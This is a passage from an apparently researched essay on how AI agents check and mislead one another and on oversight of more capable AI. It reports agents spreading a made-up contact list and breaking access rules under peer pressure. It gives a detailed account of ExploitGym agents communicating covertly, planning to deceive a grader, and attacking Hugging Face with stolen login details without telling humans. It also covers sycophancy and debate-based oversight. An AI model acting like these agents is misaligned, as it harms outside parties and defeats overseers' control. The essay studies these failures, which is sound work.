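The closest evidence comes from two studies by one researcher. In *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces, including computer programs, tutorials and scripts for talks, and Song planted five errors in each. The model then reviewed them under different conditions. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) added models from other companies as reviewers. The table's last row comes from Park and Choi's experiment with the sign-up page, and its figures are not comparable with the others.

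| Checker | Best available figures |
|---|---|
| Same model, same conversation | Found 28% of planted errors, and 23% when asked to review a second time |
| Same model, fresh conversation | Found 27% of planted errors; two such reviews together found 43% |
| Different model | GPT-5.4 and one fresh review by Claude together found 57% |
| Program that measures the result | Accepted no unhelpful changes, compared with 40% for a model that read the files |

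Reviewing in a fresh conversation helped surprisingly little. It produced fewer false alarms than a single review in the original conversation, but the overall difference could easily be chance. It clearly beat a second review in the original conversation, which mostly added bad complaints. Song first reported that a fresh conversation also beat a single review, but that advantage was no longer statistically significant after Song averaged several runs and excluded one with doubtful records. It would still be significant with that run included, so it is unclear from these data whether a fresh conversation is better than a single review.

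Other evidence suggests that a model's own conversation can make it miss errors. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models failed, on average, to correct 64.5 per cent of errors in their own output that they could correct when someone else made them. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced this failure rate by 89.3 per cent. Most of these models had little training in correcting themselves. Newer models often write "Wait" without prompting, which may be why Claude reviewed its own work about as well in either conversation.

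A review by Claude and one by another company's model together found more errors than two fresh reviews by Claude. The mixed pair shared 37 to 46 per cent of their findings, compared with 52 per cent for the two reviews by Claude, which would explain the difference. But GPT-5.4 may simply be a better reviewer, since two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair. A different model didn't always help, as Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is cheaper and less capable, scored lower than Claude reviewing its own work in the original conversation. Song published the study without peer review and couldn't fully verify the records of Claude's reviews.

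The best evidence for a checker with access to the facts is still Park and Choi's small pilot. When they told the agent only whether the program had accepted each change, the site averaged 110 sign-ups, compared with 113 when the agent saw the measurements, so most of the benefit came from rejecting bad changes rather than from the agent learning what visitors liked.

Tests also miss some errors, and an agent that can see the tests may pass them without doing the job. Park and Choi cite a 2026 study, *SpecBench*, in which programming agents passed visible tests more often than hidden ones, and the gap grew with the length of the task.

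### When a reviewer helps

A separate reviewer can improve results a lot, even if it is another copy of the same model. In 2025 Yichen Huang and Lin Yang had a model write proofs for that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. A second copy of the model, with different instructions, checked each proof line by line and listed its errors and gaps, and the first copy revised the proof until it passed repeated checks. With this method, each of three models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5, solved five of the six problems. In a separate evaluation, the same models had earned between 21 and 38 per cent of the points when they submitted the best of 32 attempts. The two methods used different amounts of computing, so reviewing may not explain the whole improvement.

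Park and Choi's stronger model, by contrast, was a poor judge of changes to the sign-up page, because the visitors' reactions were not in the files. It did well when the page only had to meet written requirements. A gap in a proof is likewise visible in the text, so a careful reader can find it even if she has the same training as the author. Park and Choi also cite a 2025 study of programming agents, *EvilGenie*, in which a model that read the agents' work was so good at spotting cheating that hidden tests added little.

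Some of the most impressive teams include a critic, but nobody has measured how much the critic contributes. Zou built a virtual laboratory in which an AI professor directs AI students and another agent looks for mistakes in everyone's work. The team designed proteins to target mutated versions of the virus that causes Covid-19, and two looked most promising in simple laboratory tests. Science News describes no trial of the same team without its critic, so the professor, the students or the laboratory tests may have contributed more to the result than the critic did.

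## When do AI agents lead one another astray?

Zou's virtual laboratory had an agent whose job was to look for mistakes. In groups without such a critic, agents may accept one another's claims without checking them, and a claim that one agent made up can spread to the whole group.

### The list of 93 contacts

In May 2025 the agents in the AI Village set out to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. The four agents were eventually o3 from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 from Anthropic. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, the organisers' own account, o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people, having already invented a budget and a phone. It told Sonnet to look up the list. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file, and made an empty one called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93" (Resonance was the story's title).

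All four agents then spent four days trying to recover the list. Several people told them that it had never existed, but they went on searching. Opus tried to rebuild it from its own mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the agents and the project's help desk. According to AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, a timeline that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote and that may contain mistakes, o3 even reported digital fingerprints of files that weren't there. Eventually the agents accepted that there was no list. AI Digest's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* puts the cost at more than eight hours and blames "sycophantic agreement" for spreading the belief. (This may be the hallucinated document that Kozobarich describes, though in her account the search took a day.)

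The other agents tended to accept o3's claims without checking them and write them into their memory files. When the agents also came to believe that they had lost some sign-ups for the event, an organiser told them that "one of you hallucinated that and then you all recorded it to your memory". An agent that later doubts the list exists will find it in its own notes and hear from three colleagues that it is real. Their agreement adds no evidence beyond o3's original claim, because they all got the idea from o3.

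Using models from different companies didn't prevent this, because only o3 made up the list and the others accepted it. A developer who picks models that tend to make different mistakes therefore loses much of the benefit if the models see one another's claims before making their own judgements.

However, agents don't take up everything that others share. Gemini made pictures for the story and managed to email one to all the other agents, who ignored it. AI Digest doesn't know why some information spreads through the group and some doesn't. The list may have had an advantage because the agents, who needed 100 guests and eventually got 23, could use it if they could find it.

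### How a majority can trap a group

The Village is a single case, and nobody reran it without o3. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) ran controlled experiments on how opinions spread, using nine models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions on subjects ranging from immigration to whether cats are better than dogs.

In a typical run, 50 copies of the same model each start with one of two opinions, A or B. The software picks a copy at random, shows it which opinion each of the other 49 supports, and asks it to choose one. The copy sees no reasons and has no memory of earlier rounds, so it doesn't know which opinion it supported before. The software records its choice, picks another copy, and repeats this many times.

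Let *m* be the share of the group that supports A minus the share that supports B, so that it runs from −1 to 1. For almost all the models and opinions, a single formula fitted the chance that the next copy would choose A:

*P*(*m*) = ½ {tanh[*β*(*m* + *h*)] + 1}

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. The number *β* measures how strongly the copies follow the majority, and *h* measures how far they lean towards A regardless of what the others support. The table shows the result for two invented groups, both with *β* = 2.

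| Share supporting A now | Chance that the next copy chooses A, with a slight leaning (*h* = 0.1) | The same chance, with a stronger leaning (*h* = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 77% |
| 40% | 40% | 60% |
| 30% | 23% | 40% |
| 10% | 6% | 12% |

Support for A grows whenever the chance of choosing it is higher than its current share. This is always true in the group with the stronger leaning, so that group returns to A from any starting point. The group with the slight leaning also moves towards A from an even split, but if A's share falls below about 40 per cent, it keeps falling until only 3 or 4 per cent support A. The copies haven't changed and would still lean towards A in an evenly divided group, but they now hardly ever choose it.

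Unlike the urns in the last section, these groups tend to drift one way or the other. A group can get trapped here only if *β* is greater than 1, meaning that copies respond to a small majority more than in proportion to its size, and the leaning *h* is weak enough. For *β* = 2, *h* must be below about 0.27.

Real models behaved much as the formula predicts. When copies of Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, started evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", they always moved towards the first. When 70 per cent started with "biological sex classification", some runs ended with each opinion, and when 90 per cent did, nearly every run ended with "biological sex classification". When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, the same model always came back to renewable energy. According to the fitted values, Gemma could get trapped on more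 than 60 per cent of the pairs, a small Gemini model on about 60 per cent, and GPT-5-mini on about 30 per cent.

De Marzo and colleagues also added stubborn agents, which never changed their opinion, and later removed them. Thirty-five were enough to turn 50 copies of Gemma against gender self-identification, and the copies stayed against it after the stubborn agents were removed. On renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect. In the invented group with the slight leaning, the formula implies that about 15 would be enough to turn 50 copies permanently. In some of the real cases, it would take fewer than a tenth of the group's size.

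In this study, a group is "misaligned" if it ends up with the opposite opinion to the one it would have reached from an even split, even if the question is only whether to prefer tea or coffee. Many of the pairs have no correct answer, so the copies aren't getting facts wrong on them. The set-up also makes it hard for the copies to resist the majority, because they can't remember their own views or argue for them. Most of the models were small, and the researchers turned off or minimised reasoning in those that had it. Agents with memories and reasons of their own might resist for longer, but De Marzo and colleagues report that more capable models follow majorities more closely.

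### Teammates who change their minds

Agents risk little by supporting an opinion, so it matters whether they also follow one another in breaking rules. The security company Check Point tested this, and its engineer Viljami Laurmaa describes the results in *AI agents fall for peer group pressure*. An agent on a finance team had to write a report that required a file from a folder it wasn't allowed to open. To obey the rule, it had to say that it was stuck and ask for help. Before each step, it read a board with messages from ten teammates, all scripted by the researchers.

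The agent broke the rule against opening the folder less often when its teammates argued for opening it. It broke the rule in 33 per cent of runs without any persuasion, but in 11 per cent when teammates insisted that the restriction no longer applied and that several of them had already read the file. It did so in 9 per cent of runs when they argued that the benefits outweighed the drawbacks, and in 17 per cent when one of them asked it to return a favour. The agent replied to one of these arguments that the rule was "categorical".

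Teammates who changed their minds had the opposite effect. They agreed to obey the rule, then reported that they had reconsidered and opened the folder. They gave no reasons and didn't ask the agent to do the same. In this series the agent broke the rule in 44 per cent of runs when no teammates changed their minds, 74 per cent when four did, and 98 per cent when eight did. Asch's subjects reacted in much the same way when an ally changed sides.

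Laurmaa suggests that the agent treats a reversal as a sign that something has changed, but recognises an argument as pressure. That is plausible, and if eight careful colleagues all changed course, it wouldn't be foolish to infer that something had changed. But the more teammates reversed, the more of them had also broken the rule, so the test doesn't separate the effect of teammates changing their minds from the effect of how many broke the rule. It would help to know what the agent does when eight teammates calmly open the folder from the start.

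The agent broke the rule more than 400 times after at least one teammate had reversed, and never mentioned a teammate as a reason. In about 90 per cent of these cases it gave no explanation. The comparison between runs makes clear that the others had influenced it, but someone who read only its log would not learn this.

This result comes from Check Point, which sells a product that blocks such actions and recommends it at the end of the article. The article doesn't name the model. The researchers also adjusted the task until the agent broke the rule about half the time, which makes any influence easier to detect. An agent that obeyed the rule more reliably might have been influenced much less.

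### Twelve hundred agents find one another

In July 2026, a far larger group of agents influenced one another without any script. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use one specified flaw to break into a practice program and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI intended the agents to have no contact, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

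OpenAI let three outsiders study the records: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), gives the fullest account of how the agents behaved.

It began on the evening of 8 July, when one agent asked others for help. It had concluded that its task was impossible, because the flaw it had to use could not give it the flag. It was probably right. By one estimate, 30 to 40 per cent of ExploitGym's programs can't be broken into in the specified way. The agent had noticed that many others were using the same store of software, and that it could leave short notes there, so it left one asking for ideas.

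Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Newcomers were often thrilled, and one wrote in its reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". The founder didn't seem to realise that the others were following its example, and concluded that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time.

By 13 July the agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and had developed customs to manage them. On 9 July one agent set up a mailbox for itself, but nobody used it. Hours later another agent did the same, apparently independently, and the practice spread. After an agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began to sign their messages cryptographically, although at least one agent acted on a signature without checking it. Agents claimed tasks, and could veto a plan or ask the others to wait. This sometimes worked well, but one agent gave the others about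 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal and took their silence as consent.

The group also acquired a leader. About ten hours after the board began, an agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger budget. The founder gave the newcomer its notes. The newcomer decided to delegate, and while it was active it issued about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. In a random sample of 30 agents, Wijk and colleagues found that nine had at some point received work that originated with the newcomer.

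### An examiner who wasn't there

Within hours of the first message, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any of their tasks without breaking into anything. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an examiner, probably another AI model, would read the record of each agent's work and fail any agent that hadn't used the specified flaw. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI used no such examiner, and the agents could have got perfect scores by simply submitting the flags.

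The agents spent days on ways to deceive the examiner. If the flag had already appeared in an agent's record, the others called that agent "poisoned", because they thought the examiner would notice. The founder passed this belief about the scoring on to its successor in its handover, and the successor organised hundreds of agents around the problem.

Unlike the list of 93 contacts, this was a reasonable guess, because the agents' instructions said that they would fail if they used any other approach. But they had no way to check it. An agent's score came only after its run had ended, when it could no longer tell the others what had happened.

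The agents understood this and tried to get round it. They recruited volunteers, usually agents with little budget left, to submit their work in ways that might send back information about the scoring. Others risked wrecking their own task in related experiments. One volunteer's experiment revealed the beginning of the command that started the scoring program, but not the mistake. Recruiters could be insistent, telling one reluctant agent that it had nothing to lose because it was already poisoned, and that its sacrifice would help hundreds of others. The agent weighed this against a "gut" feeling that it shouldn't throw away its remaining budget, and apparently went ahead. If Wijk and colleagues are right about the scoring, a poisoned agent could still have passed, so it did have something to lose.

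The same group dropped other false beliefs quickly. The agents' workspaces sometimes crashed and restarted, and an early theory was that they lacked memory. That theory lost support when other agents reported restarts despite having plenty of memory. When one agent wrongly predicted the next wave of restarts, the others soon said so. Another agent volunteered to try to force a restart and never posted again. Within about ten minutes, the rest were warning everyone not to repeat the experiment.

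The group was better placed to answer these questions than any one agent, because each member could report something the others hadn't seen. But no member could report a score, however large the group was. Contact with one another therefore corrected the agents' beliefs where events could test them, but preserved the one belief that none of them could test.

### Joining the attack

The agents turned to Hugging Face hoping it held earlier ExploitGym records showing how the scoring worked. On 10 July one of them found working login details exposed online. Early the next morning the same agent found a way to read data on the company's servers, and another confirmed it. Until then about a fifth of the agents on the board had taken part in the attack. The share soon rose above 90 per cent, and agents that discovered the board during this period usually joined in quickly.

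The agents generally knew that the attack was out of bounds. Wijk and colleagues had between 10 and 30 records checked for this and found that agents often said so in their reasoning. They saw no agent conclude that the attack was a legitimate part of its task. One agent noted that it was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

That sounds like pure conformity, but most of the agents also had a practical reason. An AI model classified the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several for each:

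| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to their task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details more generally | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents or the group | 21 |

Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check these classifications in detail, but they list a general inclination to help "peers" as one reason agents joined the attack. The agents' behavior elsewhere is good evidence of that inclination. They freely shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and some gave up their remaining chances for the group. In the attack itself, helping others seems to have been a less common motive than wanting to know how to pass.

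One agent recognised another's uploads as "malicious activity" and decided to stay away. A second agent realised that it could shut down or delete some of Hugging Face's machines and held back, but it kept using the stolen login details. If the first agent had refused openly, it might have encouraged others to resist, as Asch's dissenters did. But it refused in its private reasoning, and Wijk and colleagues mention no message telling the other agents.

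The group did enforce one limit. An agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but worried that this would be a form of manipulation, so it asked the board for consent. Another agent vetoed the email for the same reason, and the first obeyed. The agent that objected had found the login details and the first way into the servers, so it could apply an ethical rule to another agent's plan while breaking a more important one itself.

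No agent alerted a human. The investigators searched about 1,300 records and found only three to six cases in which an agent considered it. Some of these agents thought reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no way to do it, though they didn't look for one. A few raised their concerns on the message board instead, treating it as an authority. So only other agents on the board could have objected, and most of them were taking part.

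The attack did not end through a change of mind among the agents. Around 1.30 in the morning of 12 July, many of them, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think that something outside the agents' control shut them down. The agents were also losing interest because their search had found nothing useful about the scoring. On 13 July, Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents.

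### One of the suspects reads the files

The investigators had six days at OpenAI and records that often ran to millions of tokens each, so they gave most of the reading to agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5 per cent of the agents involved in the attack were instances of the same model. (Nearly all the others were instances of an internal research model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent.)

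Wijk and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, and they worry that it made the agents look more honest or better coordinated than they were. The model also made mistakes that the researchers didn't notice for some time, and they can't rule out that it misled them on purpose. They checked samples by hand, but often had to rely on its summaries. The attackers had also altered small parts of about 7 per cent of the records.

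The investigators weren't wholly independent either. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report and commented on drafts. They took no fee, but used about $400,000 of free computing. They say they were aware that a harsh experience might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

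The numbers of agents and messages are probably about right, but the explanations of why agents acted are less certain. During their second visit, the investigators had about 285 records, which turned out to cover only about 30 per cent of the relevant activity. They said that their data was incomplete, and OpenAI then provided many more records. To test the larger set, they looked for the agents that had written 100 random messages from the board and found nearly all of them. The explanations depend much more on GPT-5.6 Sol's reading, and on reasoning that may not show what influenced the agents, as with Check Point's agent, which never mentioned its teammates.

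### Would they have done it alone?

Many of the agents were already looking for ways to cheat before they met one another. They met while searching widely for ways round their impossible tasks. Agents also cheat under other kinds of pressure. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Cheat When Operational Pressure Mounts, Research Shows* describes PropensityBench, a test by the company Scale AI and academic researchers that gives agents both permitted and forbidden tools. The article doesn't mention the agents having teammates. Under low pressure, the models misused the forbidden tools 18.6 per cent of the time on average, and that rate more than doubled when they had less time or fewer steps.

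Training may also have contributed. A researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the agents had learned to collaborate with others in certain cases, so they may have treated requests on the board as legitimate instructions. OpenAI has also said agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. If so, the agents in July may have been repeating a habit, and a model without it might have ignored the notes.

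Contact between the agents made the cheating more effective. Wijk and colleagues believe that the group did things no single agent of similar ability would have done, however long it ran, partly because some members were willing to run experiments that could ruin their own chances. One agent's discovery also became available to hundreds of agents within hours.

It is harder to tell whether contact with other agents made agents more willing to do something they should not. Participation jumped on 11 July, just after an agent had shown that the attack worked. An agent that joined then had learned that the attack was possible, that it might be useful, and that many others were doing it, and any of these could have persuaded it. Check Point's test suggests that the example of others alone can influence an agent, but it used a different task and an unnamed model.

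Tens of thousands of agents never found the board, and many of them had the same kind of impossible task. Knowing how many of these agents attacked an outside company on their own could help to answer the question, but Wijk and colleagues analysed only the agents that used the board.

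## Would an AI with no equals, or no concern for others' opinions, keep its judgement?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face spent days trying to deceive an imagined examiner, but none seems to have considered what a fair examiner would think of the deception.

Feedback from others can reveal an agent's mistakes, as when the baristas told Mona about the eggs. It can also motivate an agent that wants approval to behave well. Either effect can occur without the other. A chess player who despises her opponent can still learn from how he beat her. A vain surgeon may take great care because he wants his colleagues' admiration, yet ignore what they say about his technique.

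An AI much more capable than everyone around it might not learn of its mistakes, since nobody else could see them. An AI that didn't care what anyone thought wouldn't be moved by disapproval to correct its mistakes, though it could still learn from criticism.

### An imaginary onlooker

In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Adam Smith argued that a person who grew up without any human contact could no more judge his own character than see his own face. Among other people, he notices how they react to him and learns to see himself as they do. He can eventually judge himself without them by imagining how a fair and well-informed onlooker would see his conduct. Smith called this onlooker the impartial spectator.

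Smith's impartial spectator can disagree with the neighbours. Smith distinguished wanting praise from wanting to deserve it. Unlike a man who only wants praise, a man who wants to deserve it takes no pleasure in applause for something he didn't do.

But Smith doubted that the imaginary spectator would always be enough. He thought that when we are alone we feel too strongly about whatever concerns us, and that we need real onlookers to remind us to consult the imaginary one. A stranger does this better than a friend because he makes fewer allowances for us. Smith also noticed that some people need onlookers less than others. Mathematicians hardly mind if the public ignores them, because they can be sure that their proofs are right, whereas poets worry about their reviews because they have no such independent evidence that their poems are good.

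### Pride when nobody is watching

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has a theory of how a brain might come to have such a spectator. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (Byrnes, 2026) sets out what it would mean to build something similar into an AI. Byrnes treats the brain as a system that learns from built-in rewards. One of these, "Sympathy Reward", makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy. The same mechanism produces "Approval Reward" when the friend is thinking about you. The brain circuit behind both rewards is his own proposal and has not been established.

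Suppose a baker's friends admire honesty. One of them hears her tell a customer that a loaf is yesterday's and looks pleased, which the baker finds rewarding. Later, just imagining the friend's reaction gives her a fainter version of the same pleasure. After some years she thinks of herself as honest, is proud of it, and tells the truth even when nobody she admires is in the shop. Byrnes points out that people even care how they would look to a cartoon character. Someone with this motive can't be tempted to manipulate the audience, because the audience doesn't exist.

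Psychologists describe a similar result without relying on this mechanism. According to *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations*, people have mechanisms for learning the rules around them, following those rules and punishing people who break them, and these mechanisms seem to work largely automatically.

It is less clear whether pride would survive great power. Byrnes argues both sides in an imaginary dialogue. The pessimist observes that when Byrnes is tempted to lie, he pictures himself getting caught. A system clever enough to find lies that nobody could detect would have nothing to picture. People also go off the rails without social contact, the pessimist adds, and when they have unchecked power over others. The optimist replies that Byrnes worries about lies that nobody would mind, and hardly worries about annoying people by disagreeing with them, provided he is sure he's right.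 So he must care about being honest and correct, not just about avoiding disgrace. The optimist also mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who held great power in Singapore for thirty years and "stayed pretty sane and humble". (Some of the opponents he jailed without trial might have put it differently.)

One reader of the notes replied that being sure you're right may already include expecting your peers to eventually agree. If so, even someone who stubbornly tells the truth depends on an audience, though a future one, much like Peirce's community of inquirers. All of this evidence comes from one man's introspection and one politician's career. Byrnes concludes that some virtue can withstand extreme differences in power, but only if the agent acquired it in the right way.

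### Why indifference might mean ruthlessness

*Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (Byrnes, 2026), an essay about artificial superintelligence, argues that a very capable AI without such drives would lie, cheat and steal whenever that helped it get what it wanted. Byrnes thinks an AI that founds companies or invents new sciences can find actions that work in only two ways. It can copy what skilled people do, or it can search for whatever actions bring about the result it wants.

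A search of the second kind uses any means available unless something rules them out. It tends to turn "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying". Byrnes says today's language models are milder because they get most of their ability from imitating people, who mostly aren't ruthless. But he doubts that imitation can take an AI far beyond what people already know. He imagines sealing millions of models in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years and opening it to find whole new sciences. To make such discoveries, the models would have to keep learning from results, and in time that learning would override the habits they picked up from human writing.

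Some readers disagreed. One thought it more likely than not that developers could prevent this by continuing to train a model's character while it learned. The reader argued that people interpret new experience through the values they already hold, which often strengthens those values. The reader also doubted that copying and searching are the only possibilities, since people learn from surprises without copying anybody or pursuing a goal.

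Nobody has built the kind of AI Byrnes has in mind, so both sides are guessing. The attack on Hugging Face gives his view some support, since models that had learned from human writing knowingly broke the rules. But some of the agents made sacrifices for the group, which a sociopath would not do.

Even if he is right, a ruthless AI needn't lose touch with the facts. To deceive people well, it would need an accurate idea of what they believe. It could be sane and still have terrible judgement about what it was entitled to do.

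### Having to explain yourself

Caring about other people's opinions can also make thinking worse. In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed research on how people think when they expect to have to justify themselves to someone. They found that this expectation leads to more careful and self-critical thinking mainly when people learn of it before they form an opinion and don't know what their audience thinks. It also helps if the audience is well informed, wants an accurate answer, has a legitimate reason to ask, and cares how people reasoned and not just what they concluded.

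Tetlock had shown in 1983 that it matters when people learn they will have to explain their judgement. People read the evidence in a criminal case, some starting with the evidence of guilt and others with the evidence of innocence. Those who didn't expect to explain their verdict gave too much weight to whatever they read first, while those who knew from the start that they would have to explain it did not. People who found out only after reading the evidence did no better than those who never had to explain themselves.

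When people know their audience's view, they tend to move towards it, which saves them from thinking the question through. People who have already committed to a position look for ways to defend it. Accountability can even cause mistakes, because people anxious to show they considered everything may give weight to irrelevant details.

These findings are about people, and a language model may respond differently. But a chatbot often works in the least helpful of these conditions, because the user has already told it what they think.

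### How training rewards agreement

Developers commonly train chatbots by having people choose the better of two replies, over many pairs. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these choices and scores each reply. The developers then adjust the chatbot to earn higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

This process can turn a slight preference into a strong habit. Suppose that when a user is wrong, 60 per cent of the people comparing replies prefer the one that agrees with him, perhaps because they don't notice the mistake. Under the usual assumptions, ideal training changes the chatbot's odds of agreeing as follows, where *β* is the strength of the penalty:

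new odds = old odds × (0.6/0.4)^(1/*β*)

If the penalty *β* is 1 and the chatbot was originally as likely to correct the user as to agree, it will now agree 60 per cent of the time. With a weaker penalty of 0.1, the odds of agreeing become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so it will agree 98 per cent of the time. The people who chose the replies didn't want a chatbot that agrees this often, and 40 per cent of them preferred the correction.

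In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which reply people preferred. When a user asked Claude 1.3 whether it was sure of a correct answer, it wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions.

Training on approval may also make errors harder to notice. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues reported in 2024 that such training did not make a model's answers to difficult questions more accurate, but did make them more convincing to people who had only a few minutes to check them. These people accepted wrong answers about reading passages 24 percentage points more often than before the training, and wrong computer programs 18 points more often.

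In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o whose training gave more weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It flattered people so much that the company withdrew it within days. Some expert testers had felt that something was off before the release, but OpenAI went ahead because a trial with ordinary users had gone well.

Developers have since reduced sycophancy. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 gave sycophantic replies to under 6 per cent of prompts designed to elicit them, compared with 14.5 per cent for GPT-4o. The problem is more evident in harder tests. Later in 2025, Ivo Petrov and colleagues altered mathematical theorems to make them false and asked models to prove them. GPT-5 did best of the models tested, but it still supplied a "proof" 29 per cent of the time. Smith's mathematicians could ignore the public because they knew when a proof was right, whereas GPT-5 often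 went along with the user despite having much of the same knowledge. Newer models may do better.

Byrnes thinks the fault would get worse in a more powerful AI. If it wanted people's immediate approval, it would flatter them, and if it wanted their approval in the end, it would have a reason to brainwash them. He argues that wanting to be a helpful assistant isn't enough either, because most people don't find it helpful when someone keeps telling them they're wrong. He would prefer a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd", an AI that hates being confused, enjoys understanding things, and comes to take pride in sharing what it has worked out. He expects this plan to fail, and likes it only because the others look worse.

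### Judges who know less than the debaters

People may soon have to judge the work of systems that know much more than they do. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two AIs debate in front of a weaker judge, each pointing out the other's errors. Each AI tries to win, unlike in a debate among equals who are trying to agree on an answer. The method rests on the hope that lies are easier to expose than to defend.

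In their first test, the judge was a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels that the debaters chose. In later experiments, the judge answered questions about a story that only the debaters had read. Julian Michael and colleagues ran these with human debaters in 2023, and Akbir Khan and colleagues ran them with language models in 2024.

| Judge | Accuracy without a debate | Accuracy with a debate |
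|---|---|---|
| Program that sees six pixels (2018) | 59% | 89% |
| People, with human debaters (2023) | 74%, after hearing a single adviser | 84% |
| Weaker language model (2024) | 48% | 76% |
| People, with AI debaters (2024) | 60% | 88% |

These are large gains, but the judges were weaker mainly because they lacked information. In Khan's experiment, the debaters could quote the story and the software marked which quotations were genuine, so the judges received some evidence beyond the arguments. Zachary Kenton and colleagues also tested debate on tasks, such as mathematics, in which the judge could see everything but was less able than the debaters. Debate still usually worked better than hearing a single adviser, who might be arguing for the wrong answer, but it no longer reliably beat letting the weak judge answer alone.

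*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), a more recent study by Joshua Engels and colleagues, estimates how oversight might weaken as the gap in ability grows. They had weaker models oversee stronger ones in several games and measured the gap with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. A chess player rated 400 points below her opponent can expect to score about 9 per cent. They estimate that at the same gap the overseer would win 51.7 per cent of debates, barely better than chance, and would find a flaw deliberately hidden in a computer program only 10 per cent of the time. The games are much simpler than real oversight, so the figures are a reason for caution but not a reliable forecast.

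### An AI in a ruler's position

A ruler surrounded by yes-men goes wrong partly because nobody dares to correct him. People might dare to correct a far more capable AI but not understand its work well enough to find its mistakes. If the AI wanted their approval, persuading them could be easier than being right. If it no longer needed them, it would lose nothing if they disapproved. A commenter on Byrnes's essay observes that even people who aren't sociopaths are often ruthless when they have a lot of power. The comparison with a ruler is conjecture, and it assumes that an AI would respond to power as people do.

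Such an AI might behave well if it had something to lose. Another commenter, replying to Byrnes's notes, defends a proposal by William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley to make AIs risk-averse, so that they would rather accept a small, certain payment than gamble on a rebellion. Byrnes replies that if people approve only the plans they understand, the AI has a reason to offer plans that sound good, and if they approve plans they don't understand, the AI can take what it wants without any risk.

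Neither point shows that the AI would be wrong about the world, because it could still rely on outside evidence. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, without studying any human games, and beat the strongest programs of the time. It had no equals except copies of itself, and nobody told it where it had gone wrong. It could improve using only the results of its games, which were determined by the rules.

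Few questions have answers that can be checked automatically. *LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM*, a 2023 forum post whose title refers to AI that rapidly improves itself, suggests that questions in mathematics and perhaps programming do, because software can check a proof or test a program. Its author doubts that this extends to all of science, where it can take much longer to find out whether research is correct.

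The post also speculates that a very able AI would fall short of its potential as "a lonely genius surrounded by dumber systems", because it would have no equals to teach it or discuss ideas with it. Developers could try to create those equals, but this would take a lot of computing. On the post's rough figures, an AI 2.4 times as capable as people would need 2.4 times as much text to learn from, and each piece would take 2.4 times as much computing to write. Producing all that text would therefore take about 5.8 times as much computing as simulating the writing of the whole internet.

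It would be cheaper to make copies of the AI and train some of them to disagree with it. The copies could at least follow its reasoning, and one told to find faults might look harder than the original did. But if the AI were ruthless, its copies would be too. Byrnes notes the objection that all the AIs in a debate, including the judge, might prefer to escape together. Even honest copies would share many of the original's blind spots.

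KataGo, a program that plays Go better than any human, learned mainly by playing against itself. In 2022 and 2023 Tony Wang and colleagues trained an opponent to look for its weaknesses. Amateurs could beat this opponent, but it won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo. Its main strategy was to let KataGo build a ring of stones and then surround the ring, a danger that KataGo did not detect until too late. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the strategy and won 14 games out of 15 without a computer's help.

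Millions of games against its equals had not revealed the flaw in KataGo's play, but a much weaker critic exposed it. The critic didn't have to persuade KataGo or match its skill at Go, because the final score showed that the flaw was real. It is unclear whether weak critics could also expose errors in an AI's advice on economic policy, where results may take decades to appear and people will still disagree about whether the policy worked.

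## How should checks be arranged among many AI agents?

The weak critic that exposed KataGo's flaw had one opponent, and the final score showed that the flaw was real. A company that runs many agents has to decide which agents check which others, and every check uses resources and is sometimes wrong.

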